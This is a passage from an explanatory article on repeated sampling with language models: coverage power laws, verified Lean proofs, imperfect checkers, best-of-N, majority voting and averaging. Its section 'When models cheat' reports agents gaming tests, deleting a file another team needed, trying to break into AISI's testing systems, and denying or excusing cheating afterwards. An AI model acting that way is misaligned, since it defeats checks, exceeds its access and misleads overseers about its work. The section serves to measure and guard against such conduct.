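|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 | $0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 | $0.54 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 | $0.64 |

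Stopping at the first success would have reduced the cheap model's cost further. The issues varied in difficulty, so repeated attempts helped less than the 15.9% success rate for a single attempt would suggest. Five attempts would have solved 58% of the issues if all had been equally hard, but even 250 attempts solved fewer than that.

Whether a small or a large model is better for repeated attempts depends on the task. For a fixed amount of computation, the small Llama 3 solved more problems at least once than the large one on GSM8K, MATH and MiniF2F, but the large one almost always did better on CodeContests. Using less computation per attempt doesn't help much on problems that the small model almost never solves.

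### Where the power laws come from

Brown and colleagues found that coverage often grows along a smooth curve, which Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, write as

−log(coverage) ≈ *a* *k*⁻ᵇ,

with constants *a* and *b* that depend on the model and the tasks. When coverage is high, the left side is nearly equal to the share of unsolved tasks. Each tenfold increase in attempts therefore reduces that share by the same factor, which is a power law. This is puzzling, because on any one task the chance of failure, (1 − *p*)ᵏ, shrinks exponentially, which is much faster. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed the exponential decline on each of 128 MATH problems, using the Pythia data from *Large Language Monkeys*.

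The power law appears only when tasks with very different success rates are averaged together. After *k* attempts, the loop has solved most tasks with a success rate well above 1/*k* and few of those with a rate well below it. The unsolved share is therefore roughly the share of tasks with success rates below 1/*k*. If the density of success rates near zero has the form *C* *p*ᵇ⁻¹, the average chance of failure is

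∫ (1 − *p*)ᵏ *C* *p*ᵇ⁻¹ d*p* ≈ *C* Γ(*b*) *k*⁻ᵇ,

where Γ is the gamma function and Γ(*b*) is simply a constant. Schaeffer and colleagues prove this result for large *k*. They also prove the converse under mild conditions: a power law in coverage requires success rates with this kind of density near zero.

The last column of the earlier table is an example with *b* = 0.25. About 23% of its tasks have a success rate below one in a thousand, and about 21% remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts. Halving the unsolved share takes 16 times as many attempts. Each task's chance of success stays the same however many attempts have failed, but returns diminish because the easier tasks tend to be solved first, leaving the hard ones.

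If no task has a success rate near zero, coverage approaches 100% faster than any power law. If some tasks have a success rate of exactly zero, coverage levels off below 100%. Schaeffer and colleagues also use the distribution of single-attempt success rates to forecast coverage. In tests on synthetic data, this method's error in predicting the exponent *b* was about a tenth of the error from fitting a line to the coverage curve. But 100 attempts at a task are too few to distinguish a success rate of one in a thousand from one in a million, so a forecast far beyond the data depends on the assumed shape of the distribution.

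### Sampling from reasoning models

Developers now train most leading models with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. When the problems have checkable answers, a model attempts many of them, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. This raises the success rate of single attempts, but it could also reduce the benefit of repeated attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the original models did better with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics set, the original version of a model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more problems when each version had 128 attempts. As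 training went on, models solved more problems on a single attempt but fewer within 256 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the original models' advantage. When Yue and colleagues read the original model's reasoning on 25 GSM8K problems that it rarely got right, they found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

A made-up example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a trained model has a 60% chance of success per attempt on 60% of tasks and no chance on the rest, while the original model has a 5% chance on 80% of tasks and no chance on the rest. The trained model solves 36% of tasks on the first attempt and the original only 4%, but from the 28th attempt onwards the original has solved more tasks in total.

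*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains why standard training may have this limit. Standard training reinforces the model's own successes, so it has nothing to reinforce when the model never solves a problem. The paper argues that a curriculum, or planned order of training problems, can extend what the model is able to solve. Yue and colleagues found that training a model on the reasoning of a stronger one can also do this.

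The trained model is still the better choice for most users, because few people make hundreds of attempts. The experiments also used small open models from 2025, so the results may not hold for today's largest models. Repeated attempts did help one strong reasoning model from that year, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro. In two runs on 48 very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, it solved six problems each time and eight different problems in total. Newer models score far higher. The two runs also used different software, which may explain some of the difference in which problems they solved.

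### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics is the clearest case of a reliable check on an unreliable generator. In Lean, theorems and proofs are written as code, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Another program, such as Comparator, confirms that the model hasn't changed the theorem, left gaps in the proof or added assumptions. A proof that passes both checks proves the theorem as stated in Lean, however many faulty proofs the model wrote first.

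Repeated attempts can be cheap. In *Eureka*, Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran an inexpensive open-weight model on 2,012 tasks in mathematics and program verification. It proved 83.4% of them on the first attempt and 94.2% after restarts. On PutnamBench, a set of 672 problems from an American undergraduate competition, it proved 670 at an average cost of 17 cents per problem, including failures. Most other systems that proved a similar share cost between $3.52 and $74 per problem. Across all 2,012 tasks, 58% of the spending went on the runs that produced proofs, 15% on earlier attempts at tasks the system later proved, and 27% on tasks it never proved.

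Each restart begins with the partial proof and notes from the previous one, so the formula for independent attempts doesn't apply. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) built a simple system that keeps a model working on one proof, with feedback from Lean, until the proof passes or the money runs out. On five open problems, extending one attempt could cost less than starting again. But when single runs fell short of more specialised systems, rerunning the unsolved problems from scratch closed most of the gap.

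### Successes per problem tried

A list of problems that AI has solved doesn't show how often it fails. The mathematician Terence Tao complained in a 2026 lecture that "successes are announced and failures are not". *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, likewise criticizes a public list of AI work on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős because the list doesn't give the number of problems people tried.

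In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026), Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues ran a Google DeepMind system on 353 formal statements of open Erdős problems and solved 9. They then gave a simpler version 100 separate attempts at each of the nine, and it solved them all, with diminishing returns as they grouped more attempts together. But the first system had already shown that these problems were solvable, and the cost per solved problem leaves out the 344 it failed to solve. The same system proved 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) later gave general-purpose models one attempt at each of the 492, with a limit of $50, and the best model solved 30%. The share solved rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending.

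*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests models on harder problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős problems, selected 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Five models had one attempt at each, with a limit of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two and the others solved none. At a success rate of 3%, a solution costs about $10,000, which Adamczewski and Bloom consider modest for an important open problem.

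They also made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and different settings, and success rates varied widely between conjectures. The model solved one conjecture in six of six attempts, another in four of four, a third in two of four, and two more in one of three attempts each. It failed in all 172 attempts on 56 other conjectures. With only two to five attempts at each, little can be concluded about any one of them, but if their average success rate had been 2%, the chance of 172 failures would have been only about 3%. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the first run, so the three additional solutions cost about $67,000 each.

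A success rate near zero applies to a particular model, setup and budget, and it can change quickly. According to the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by the end of October. Many of these solutions came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs.

### Whether the formal statement is the right one

When Lean accepts a proof, the main risk is that the Lean statement differs from the question somebody wanted to answer. Lean's kernel is rarely at fault, although a bug in the software around it once let through at least three faulty proofs by a DeepSeek model. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) checked the statements in five widely used sets of Lean problems, including variant versions. Their software found 398 defects that it could prove mechanically, such as theorems with counterexamples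 or contradictory assumptions. Some errors come from Lean's own conventions. Subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, and dividing by zero also gives 0, so a statement can look right and mean something else. Others come from leaving out a condition, such as the requirement that a space have finitely many dimensions.

Repeated attempts tend to make this problem worse, because misstated conjectures are often easier to settle than correctly stated ones. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 formal conjectures are misstated, and that a system settles 80% of those but only 3% of the others. It will settle about 16 misstated conjectures and 29 correctly stated ones. About a third of its results will therefore be about misstated conjectures, even though only 2% of the conjectures were misstated and every proof is valid.

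A surprisingly easy result can reveal a mistake in the formal statement. Moalla and colleagues' system produced a short disproof of a Lean version of the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in the early 2000s, because that version lacked a hypothesis. Tsoukalas and colleagues had experts compare the Lean statement with the original conjecture after every Erdős solution. For the integer sequences, they also required the system to prove that each formal definition gave the right first few terms. Checking a statement is usually much less work than checking a proof, and the proofs in Moalla and colleagues' runs were up to 7,124 lines long.

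Sometimes the original question is unclear. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes an AI proof of a problem whose vague published wording left Erdős's intention uncertain. The answer to another Erdős problem depends on the definition of "density", a measure of what share of the whole numbers a set contains. Tsoukalas and colleagues' system disproved the conjecture under one definition and proved it under a second, but it is still open under a third.

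## Trying many times when the check makes mistakes

Lean's kernel almost never accepts a faulty proof, but few checks are as strict. A test suite can leave out an input on which the program fails, and a model that grades answers can approve a convincing wrong answer. A loop that stops at the first accepted answer then returns this false positive to the user as a correct answer.

Let α be the share of wrong answers that the check accepts (its false-positive rate) and β the share of right answers that it rejects. An attempt is right and accepted with probability *p*(1 − β), and wrong but accepted with probability (1 − *p*)α. The precision, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct, is therefore

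*p*(1 − β) / [*p*(1 − β) + (1 − *p*)α].

Suppose a task has a success rate of 10%, and the check accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, the check accepts the 100 right answers and 45 of the 900 wrong ones, so the precision is 100/145, or 69%. More attempts make it more likely that the check accepts something, but an accepted answer has a 69% chance of being right whether it comes on the first attempt or the fiftieth.

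*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the chance of ending up with a right answer after at most *N* attempts as the precision multiplied by 1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ, where *s* is the probability that the check accepts any one attempt. With a perfect check, 22 attempts at this task have a 90% chance of producing a right answer. With the imperfect check, they have a 67% chance of producing a right answer, a 30% chance of a wrong one and a 3% chance of no accepted answer.

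The formula is simpler in terms of odds. The check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by (1 − β)/α, which is 20 here, so odds of 1 to 9 become 20 to 9. For a user to be 99% sure of an accepted answer, the check must let through at most about one wrong answer in 900. A harder task, with a success rate of 1%, needs a stricter check that lets through at most one in 10,000.

Rejecting right answers lowers precision unless α is zero, because the loop tries again and may then accept a wrong answer. If the check in the example also rejected half of the right answers, precision would fall from 69% to 53%.

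### Later acceptances are less reliable

As the number of attempts grows, precision stays constant on a single task but falls across a mixed set of tasks. Suppose the success rate is 50% on half the tasks and 1% on the other half, and the check again accepts all right answers and 5% of wrong ones.

| Attempts allowed per task | Ends with a right answer | Ends with a wrong answer | Ends with nothing | Share of accepted answers that are right |
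|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5% | 3.7% | 70.8% | 87% |
| 3 | 43.9% | 9.1% | 47.0% | 83% |
| 10 | 51.4% | 21.5% | 27.1% | 71% |
| 50 | 55.6% | 42.0% | 2.3% | 57% |
| No limit | 56.0% | 44.0% | 0% | 56% |

Accepted answers are right 95% of the time on the easy tasks and 17% of the time on the hard ones. Most easy tasks leave the loop after an attempt or two, so later attempts go almost entirely to hard tasks. An answer accepted on the first attempt is right 87% of the time, compared with 45% on the fifth and 18% on the tenth. It therefore makes sense to record how many attempts each answer took and recheck the late ones first.

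Raising the limit from ten attempts to fifty adds about 4 right answers and 21 wrong ones per 100 tasks. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed error does. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the best limit in this example is four attempts. If it does four times as much harm, the best limit is two, and if it does eight times as much, the user shouldn't run the loop at all. These results assume that the attempts themselves are free.

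Developers who train models on accepted answers face the same problem. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) warns that with very many attempts, flawed solutions that would rarely have passed the check in a small sample are accepted and become training data.

### The limits of weaker models

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested this argument on real programs. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python exercises with a few tests per exercise, and HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests for the same exercises. The original tests served as the check, and the extended tests showed which accepted programs were correct. For most models, they had 200 programs per HumanEval exercise and 50 per MBPP exercise. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o.

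One exercise is to write a program that finds the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a program that also turned each of them into a whole number, so 2.5 became 2. The program passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers, but failed the extended tests.

The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. This follows from the formula, since a lower success rate reduces precision even when α stays the same. Precision also limits the success rate, however many attempts are made. For many of the weaker models, this limit was below GPT-4o's success rate on a single unchecked attempt, so they could not have matched GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. Poor tests were common. On 70 of 150 HumanEval exercises and 128 of 321 MBPP exercises, less than 90% of the accepted programs were right.

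Stroebl and colleagues point out that these errors would have been invisible if the same tests had been used for both the check and the final score. This is a reason to be cautious about the earlier comparison, in which five attempts by a cheap model beat one by GPT-4o on SWE-bench Lite. That comparison used the benchmark's own tests to identify the successful attempts, and a user with weaker tests would have accepted some wrong ones.

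To find the best limit on attempts, they gave each correct program a value of 1 and each false positive a penalty between 0 and 8, and treated computation as free. The best limit was often below ten, and it was zero when the penalty was high enough. At a penalty of 4, it was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models in the comparison.

Their theoretical model shows why the limits are so low. Its figures are based on Llama 3.1 8B. The success rate is 87% on the 58% of tasks that are easy and 13% on the 42% that are hard. The check accepts a quarter of wrong programs. The first attempt produces an accepted right program 56% of the time and a false positive, meaning an accepted wrong program, 11% of the time. After one rejection, the chance that the task is hard rises from 42% to 83%, so a second attempt produces an accepted right program 26% of the time and a false positive 19%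 of the time. On a third attempt, the figures are 15% and 21%. If a false positive does as much harm as a right program does good, the user should stop after two attempts. If it does ten times as much harm, even the first attempt has a negative expected value.

The best limit on attempts varied a good deal between models. The share of false positives rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for Code Llama, so Code Llama could make many more attempts when errors did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. They also used only tests written by people, and assumed that these never rejected a correct program. Tests written by a model may accept more wrong programs and reject some correct ones.

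### Newer evidence

In October 2026, Iyengar reanalysed published attempts from 26 models and 175 programming agents, using several kinds of check, and found the same ceiling. Forecasts that extrapolated coverage, and so assumed a perfect check, were off by 6 to 24 percentage points from the success rate with real checks. Many of the attempts came from models released in 2024 or earlier, so the results are better evidence for the mechanism than for how low the ceiling is with current models.

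Iyengar's results on HumanEval are compatible with the earlier finding by Stroebl and colleagues that weaker models produce more false positives, because the two papers measure different things. Iyengar reports α, the share of wrong programs that pass the tests. The original tests let through 1.5% of wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those by GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication, but Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong. If the weak model were right 10% of the time and the strong one 85%, these values of α would give precisions (the share of passing programs that are right) of about 88% and 95%. The strong model's precision would be higher because it writes far fewer wrong programs, even though a larger share of them pass.

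A user who switches to a better model therefore can't assume that the check will work as well as before. With reward models, which are trained to score answers, adjusting the passing score may be enough. Iyengar found that, at a fixed passing score, 16 of 19 reward models let through more wrong mathematics answers from Llama 3.1 70B than from the smaller 8B version. The difference disappeared when he reset the passing score so that 90% of each Llama model's right answers passed. A test suite that only passes or fails a program has no passing score to adjust.

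How strict the check should be also depends on the number of attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark related to SWE-bench Lite, one agent fixed 32.5% of issues on a single attempt. Using a model to filter out fixes it judged wrong lowered this to 25.1%, because the model also rejected some correct fixes and the agent had no second attempt to replace them. A lenient threshold worked best with two attempts, and a stricter one with four or more. If submitting a wrong fix does harm, though, filtering may be worthwhile even on a single attempt.

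False positives can help when many tasks share one budget. In simulations with a small Llama model, *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) compared ways of dividing attempts among problems. One method kept trying each problem until the check accepted an answer, then moved on to the next. With a medium-sized budget, this method correctly solved more problems when the check sometimes accepted wrong answers, because it left hopeless problems sooner. A limit on attempts per problem has the same benefit without sending the user wrong answers.

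### Choosing the highest score

Many systems generate *N* attempts, score them all and submit the highest-scoring one, rather than stopping at the first accepted answer. This method, known as best-of-*N*, always gives the user an answer, but it favors answers the scorer overrates as well as good ones.

Suppose 30% of a model's answers are right, 69% are wrong in ordinary ways, and 1% are wrong in a way that earns a higher score than any right answer. Otherwise the scorer always ranks right answers above wrong ones. Best-of-*N* succeeds if the attempts include a right answer and none that fools the scorer, which has a probability of

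0.99ᴺ − 0.69ᴺ.

The chance of selecting a correct answer is 30% with one attempt and peaks at 88% with ten. It then falls to 37% with 100 attempts and to practically zero with 1,000. The scorer's accuracy stays at 99%, but 100 attempts probably include at least one wrong answer that it rates too highly, and that answer is selected instead of a correct one.

Suppose the system instead took the first answer to reach a passing score, and both right answers and the deceptive 1% could reach that score. Its success rate would rise towards 30/31, or 97%, and stay there. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) describes theoretical work with a similar conclusion. It found that best-of-*N* may stop improving as *N* grows, and that the problem is reduced by a form of rejection sampling, which accepts answers according to their scores instead of always taking the top one.

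How well it works to pick the highest-scoring answer depends on whether the very highest scores are reliable. Iyengar tested Weaver, which combines the scores of many weak checks, on attempts by Llama 3.1 70B. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the highest-scoring answer was right 86% of the time with 4 attempts and 93% with 64. Picking from the answers that model judges accepted gave about 81%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the highest-scoring answer was right only about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% when using a single judge's verdict on each attempt. A user can find out which method works better by trying both on a few dozen tasks with known answers.

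### Combining weak checks

Several weak checks can make a strong one if they miss different errors. Suppose two checks each accept 5% of wrong answers, independently, and an answer has to pass both. Together they accept 0.25% of wrong answers, which raises the precision in the first example from 69% to 98%. But if a wrong answer that passes one check has a 50% chance of passing the other, together they accept 2.5% of wrong answers, and the precision rises only to 82%.

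Iyengar measured this with eight language models as judges, comparing the verdict of one randomly chosen judge with the majority of nine such calls. On MATH-500, a single call accepted 93.1% of right answers and 50.7% of wrong ones, while the majority accepted 95.5% and 53.4%. Extra calls raise the precision on a task only if they increase the acceptance of right answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of wrong ones. Here, on average, the acceptance of wrong answers rose by the larger factor, and the share of problems solved hardly changed. A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so extra calls mostly repeated the same mistakes.

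Extra calls helped more on GPQA. With them, the check accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and slightly more right ones, which raised the success rate with 64 attempts by 4.8 percentage points. But each call used as much of the budget as another attempt, so making nine calls per answer was never the best use of a fixed budget in Iyengar's tests.

Another approach is to look for specific errors instead of asking for an overall verdict. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a system that splits a solution into small parts, has one model propose possible errors in each, and has another confirm or dismiss every proposal. The second model is needed because a model that looks for errors will also report some that don't exist. More computation can be used to split the solution into smaller parts and propose more errors, but the system still misses any error that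 isn't proposed.

### Checking unfinished answers

For long answers, checking only at the end can be far too slow. Suppose a generator writes strings of 100 letters, choosing each letter at random from *a*, *b* and *c*, and the user wants a string without any *c*. Only about one string in 400 quadrillion qualifies. If a check rejects each *c* as it appears, the generator needs to produce only about 150 letters to complete a valid string.

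A process verifier checks a partial answer by estimating how promising it is so far. The estimate usually comes from a trained model, so it contains errors. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how small errors can build up. Suppose the verifier overrates every string ending in *a* by 10%. The generator then picks *a* about 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. The difference is barely noticeable over 100 letters, but a string of 10,000 letters contains about 238 too many *a*s, nearly five standard deviations above the expected number. Every string is still valid, but almost none looks like a typical string from an accurate process.

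A delay can be worse. In another of the paper's examples, the check's estimate always comes one step late, so it doesn't help choose the next step, and the output is the same as it would be without a check. A generator that can go back can still use the late estimate, because it shows whether the previous step was a mistake.

Their algorithm, VGB, uses this. At each point it either adds a piece to the answer or deletes the last one, choosing at random with probabilities based on the model and the check. If the check overrates a bad step, later estimates make the algorithm likely to go back and delete it. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of errors, accuracy no longer falls as answers get longer. In experiments on balanced brackets and on writing test cases for Python programs, VGB reproduced the intended mix of outputs better than simpler methods did.

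Making up for errors in the step-by-step check takes extra computation, as *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) shows for a related method that generates continuous data instead of text. When the check had large errors, the distance between the method's output and the target fell from 2.78 after 512 samples to 1.07 after 32,768, compared with 1.00 for an exact check. The errors slowed the method down without changing where it ended up. Backtracking can't make up for errors in the final score, though, which was exact in this experiment and must also be correct for VGB's guarantee of reaching the right distribution to hold.

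### When models cheat

The false positives discussed so far are accidents, as when the tests happen to leave out the inputs on which a program would fail. An AI agent that can edit files and run commands may also find a way to pass the check without doing the task, for instance by altering the tests. Researchers call this reward hacking or cheating, whether or not the model intends to deceive anyone.

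In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in an average of 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates at the high end of the range, with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1% could be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%.

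Differences this large could matter more than the quality of the tests. Suppose an agent honestly completes a task on 10% of attempts, and the check catches every honest mistake but no cheating. Then 93% of accepted results are genuine if the agent cheats on 0.8% of attempts, but only 14% are if it cheats on 62.8%. Gray Swan's rates can't be put directly into the formula, however, because they also count harmful shortcuts that don't involve fooling a test. In one case, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

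Hard tasks are particularly risky, because the honest success rate is low and the loop gives the agent many chances to cheat. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a cybersecurity task that was impossible because of a configuration error. The model kept looking for a way around the error, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. Every model that AISI tested for cheating tried to cheat at least some of the time, and more capable models were not clearly better or worse. Asking the models afterwards did not reliably reveal cheating, because they often failed to admit what they had done or described it as allowed.

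Showing an agent earlier failures, which helps with proofs in Lean, can also spread cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the instructions stated that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Rejection was a weak deterrent, since 34% of agents cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw. A loop that passes notes from one attempt to the next should therefore remove rejected cheats from the notes, not just mark them as failures.

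*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) contains programming tasks with planted loopholes and uses software to detect when an agent exploits one, so measuring cheating doesn't depend on a person or a model spotting it. A company could similarly include a few tasks in its own loop that it knows are impossible. Any result the check accepts on those tasks is a false positive.

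## Majority votes and averaged forecasts

For many questions, the user has no way to check an answer when they need it. Nobody can test a forecast before the event, and verifying an answer to a hard medical question may take as long as working it out. The user can still ask the same question several times and combine the answers, taking a vote if they are short enough to match exactly or averaging them if they are numbers.

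### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how reliable a majority vote is. Suppose an odd number *n* of voters choose between two options, one of which is right. If each voter is right with the same probability *p*, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability

Σ (*n* choose *j*) *p*ʲ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ,

where the sum runs over every *j* greater than *n*/2. As *n* grows, this probability rises towards 1 if *p* is above one half, and falls towards 0 if *p* is below it.

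If 11 independent voters are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 92% of the time. If they are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 25% of the time, so asking just one of them would be better. If each is right only 55% of the time, it takes about 270 voters for the majority to be right 95% of the time.

The margin of a vote indicates how reliable the result is. If both options were equally likely beforehand, and each voter has the same probability *p* of being right whichever option is correct, the odds that the majority is right are *p*/(1 − *p*) raised to the power of the margin. If voters are right 70% of the time, a 6 to 5 majority is no more reliable than a single voter, while an 8 to 3 majority is right about 99% of the time.

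Repeated answers from one model satisfy the theorem's conditions only for one question at a time. Each run on a given question is a separate random draw, so the votes are independent, but *p* is then the model's success rate on that question, not its overall accuracy. A model that is right on 70% of questions overall may have a success rate of 95% on one and 10% on another. A majority vote makes it more reliably right on the first and more reliably wrong on the second. A lopsided vote is therefore weak evidence that an answer is correct, because a model with a fixed misconception will give the same wrong answer every time.

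### Taking the most frequent answer

The best-known use of voting with language models is self-consistency, which Wang and colleagues introduced in the early 2020s. The model writes several chains of reasoning for the same problem, with the temperature above zero so that they differ. The software ignores the reasoning and returns the most frequent final answer. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that self-consistency raised accuracy without further training, by 17.9 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, and by 11 points on SVAMP, another arithmetic set.

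With more than two possible answers, the right one can win the vote without a majority, as long as it is more frequent than any single wrong answer. Consider two questions that a model gets right 40% of the time. On the first, the errors are spread evenly over six wrong answers, at 10% each. Out of 100 attempts, the right answer gets about 40 votes and each wrong one about 10, so the right answer practically always wins. On the second, the model gives one tempting wrong answer 45% of the time and various others 15% of the time. The right answer wins about 29% of the time with 100 attempts and 4% with 1,000. As the number of attempts grows, the right answer's chance of winning approaches 100% on the first question and 0% on the second.

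Voting therefore suits errors that vary from one attempt to the next. Arbuzov and colleagues distinguish reasoning errors from knowledge errors. A slip in a calculation can happen at any step and lead to many different wrong answers, whereas a model that lacks a fact tends to give the same wrong answer each time. They admit that they cannot tell in advance which kind of error a task will produce. A user can find out by testing a vote on questions with known answers.

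The gains from more votes can be very small. In experiments by Fortuna and Bertalanič with 13 open-weight models, going from 2 votes to 30 raised accuracy by 0.3 percentage points on GSM8K and by 1.3 points on the harder MATH-500. They could predict these results from how often each model gave each answer, with an average error of about half a point. They also tested a higher temperature on one model. Its attempts became more varied and more likely to include a right answer, but the extra variety went into wrong answers, and the vote was no more accurate.

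These results fall short of the 17.9-point gain from self-consistency, probably because the prompts asked for the answer before the explanation, so most of the models could not reason before answering. Two models reasoned first regardless of the prompt, and 30 votes raised their accuracy by 7.2 and 2.8 points. For the other 11, the change was between −1 and +1 point.

Fortuna and Bertalanič also let copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own. On GSM8K, the accuracy of a team of five copies rose from 34.1% to 61.9% by the third round. Adding one other copy helped as much as adding 29, which suggests that the extra answers were not the main cause. A good part of the gain probably came from the chance to reason further, since a single copy allowed to write five times as much text improved by 12.4 points. A user whose model answers without reasoning should therefore let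 it reason before paying for more votes.

### When more votes lower accuracy

Accuracy on a set of questions can rise with the first few votes and then fall. According to Fortuna and Bertalanič, Chen and colleagues showed in 2024 that this happens when the set contains both easy and hard questions. The table gives an example with yes-or-no questions. The model is right 85% of the time on the easy ones, which make up 60% of the set, and 40% of the time on the hard ones.

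| Votes per question | Accuracy on easy questions | Accuracy on hard questions | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 40% | 67% |
| 3 | 94% | 35% | 70% |
| 5 | 97% | 32% | 71% |
| 11 | 99.7% | 25% | 70% |
| 101 | 100% | 2% | 61% |

As votes are added, accuracy on the easy questions quickly levels off near 100%, while accuracy on the hard ones keeps falling. Overall accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most frequent answer is correct. In this example that share is 60%, which is lower than the accuracy without voting.

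More attempts also widen the gap between the correct answers a model can find and those a user can pick out. Brown and colleagues measured this gap in *Large Language Monkeys*, with a small Llama 3 model on 128 problems from MATH. The share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. When they selected one answer per problem, by majority vote or with reward models, the accuracy of the most improved method rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. With 10,000 attempts, the model produced a correct answer to 126 of the problems, but that method selected a correct answer to only 53.

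The additional coverage comes from problems where right answers are too rare to win a vote. More votes can't recover these answers, but better scoring can recover some of them, as it did when Iyengar tested Weaver's combined checks on MATH-500.

### Averaging numerical answers

If the answers are numbers, errors in opposite directions can cancel. In 1907, Francis Galton reported on a competition at a fair to guess the weight of an ox. The guesses were widely scattered, but their median was within 0.8% of the true weight.

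How much an average helps depends on how the error divides into two parts. Let *b* be the systematic error, which is the same on every run, and let *e*ᵢ be the random error of run *i*, with an average of zero and a variance of σ². The error of run *i* is *b* + *e*ᵢ, so the error of the average of *k* runs is *b* + *ē*, where *ē* is the average of the random errors. Its expected square is

E[(*b* + *ē*)²] = *b*² + 2*b* E[*ē*] + E[*ē*²] = *b*² + σ²/*k*.

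The middle term is zero because the random errors have mean zero. The last term is the variance of an average of *k* independent errors, which is σ²/*k*.

Suppose a model estimates probabilities with a systematic error of 0.10 and a scatter (σ) of 0.15. The typical error, meaning the square root of the expected squared error, is 0.18 with one run, 0.12 with the average of five and 0.11 with the average of ten. More runs can't bring it below 0.10, because averaging reduces only the scatter. Averaging *k* runs removes a share of 1 − 1/*k* of the variance, so ten runs already remove nine tenths of it.

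Unlike a majority vote, an average can't make the expected squared error worse than a typical single run's. For example, a forecaster who says 0% or 100% at random has an expected squared error of 0.5, while one who always says 50%, the average of the two, has a squared error of 0.25 whatever happens. The average can still be worse than the best run, but the user doesn't know which run that is.

Fortuna and Bertalanič measured random scatter and systematic error on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. Such estimates can be wrong by factors of thousands, so the researchers averaged their logarithms, which combines estimates of 10 and 1,000 into 100. Repeated estimates by one model typically scattered by 0.75 orders of magnitude, but the systematic error on a question was typically about 2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100. Systematic error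 made up 87% of the squared error. Averaging five runs reduced the typical size of the error, on a logarithmic scale, by about 6%, and averaging 30 did little better. Some reference answers were implausible, but the systematic share was still 82% when questions with doubtful answers were excluded.

A model can look unbiased overall and still have this problem. One of the models overestimated about as much as it underestimated, so its average error over all questions was close to zero. But its repeated estimates for any one question clustered around the same wrong value, so averaging them only brought the result closer to that value. Different models share only part of their systematic errors, so combining their estimates can remove some of the error that remains after averaging one model's answers.

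### What averaging does for forecasts

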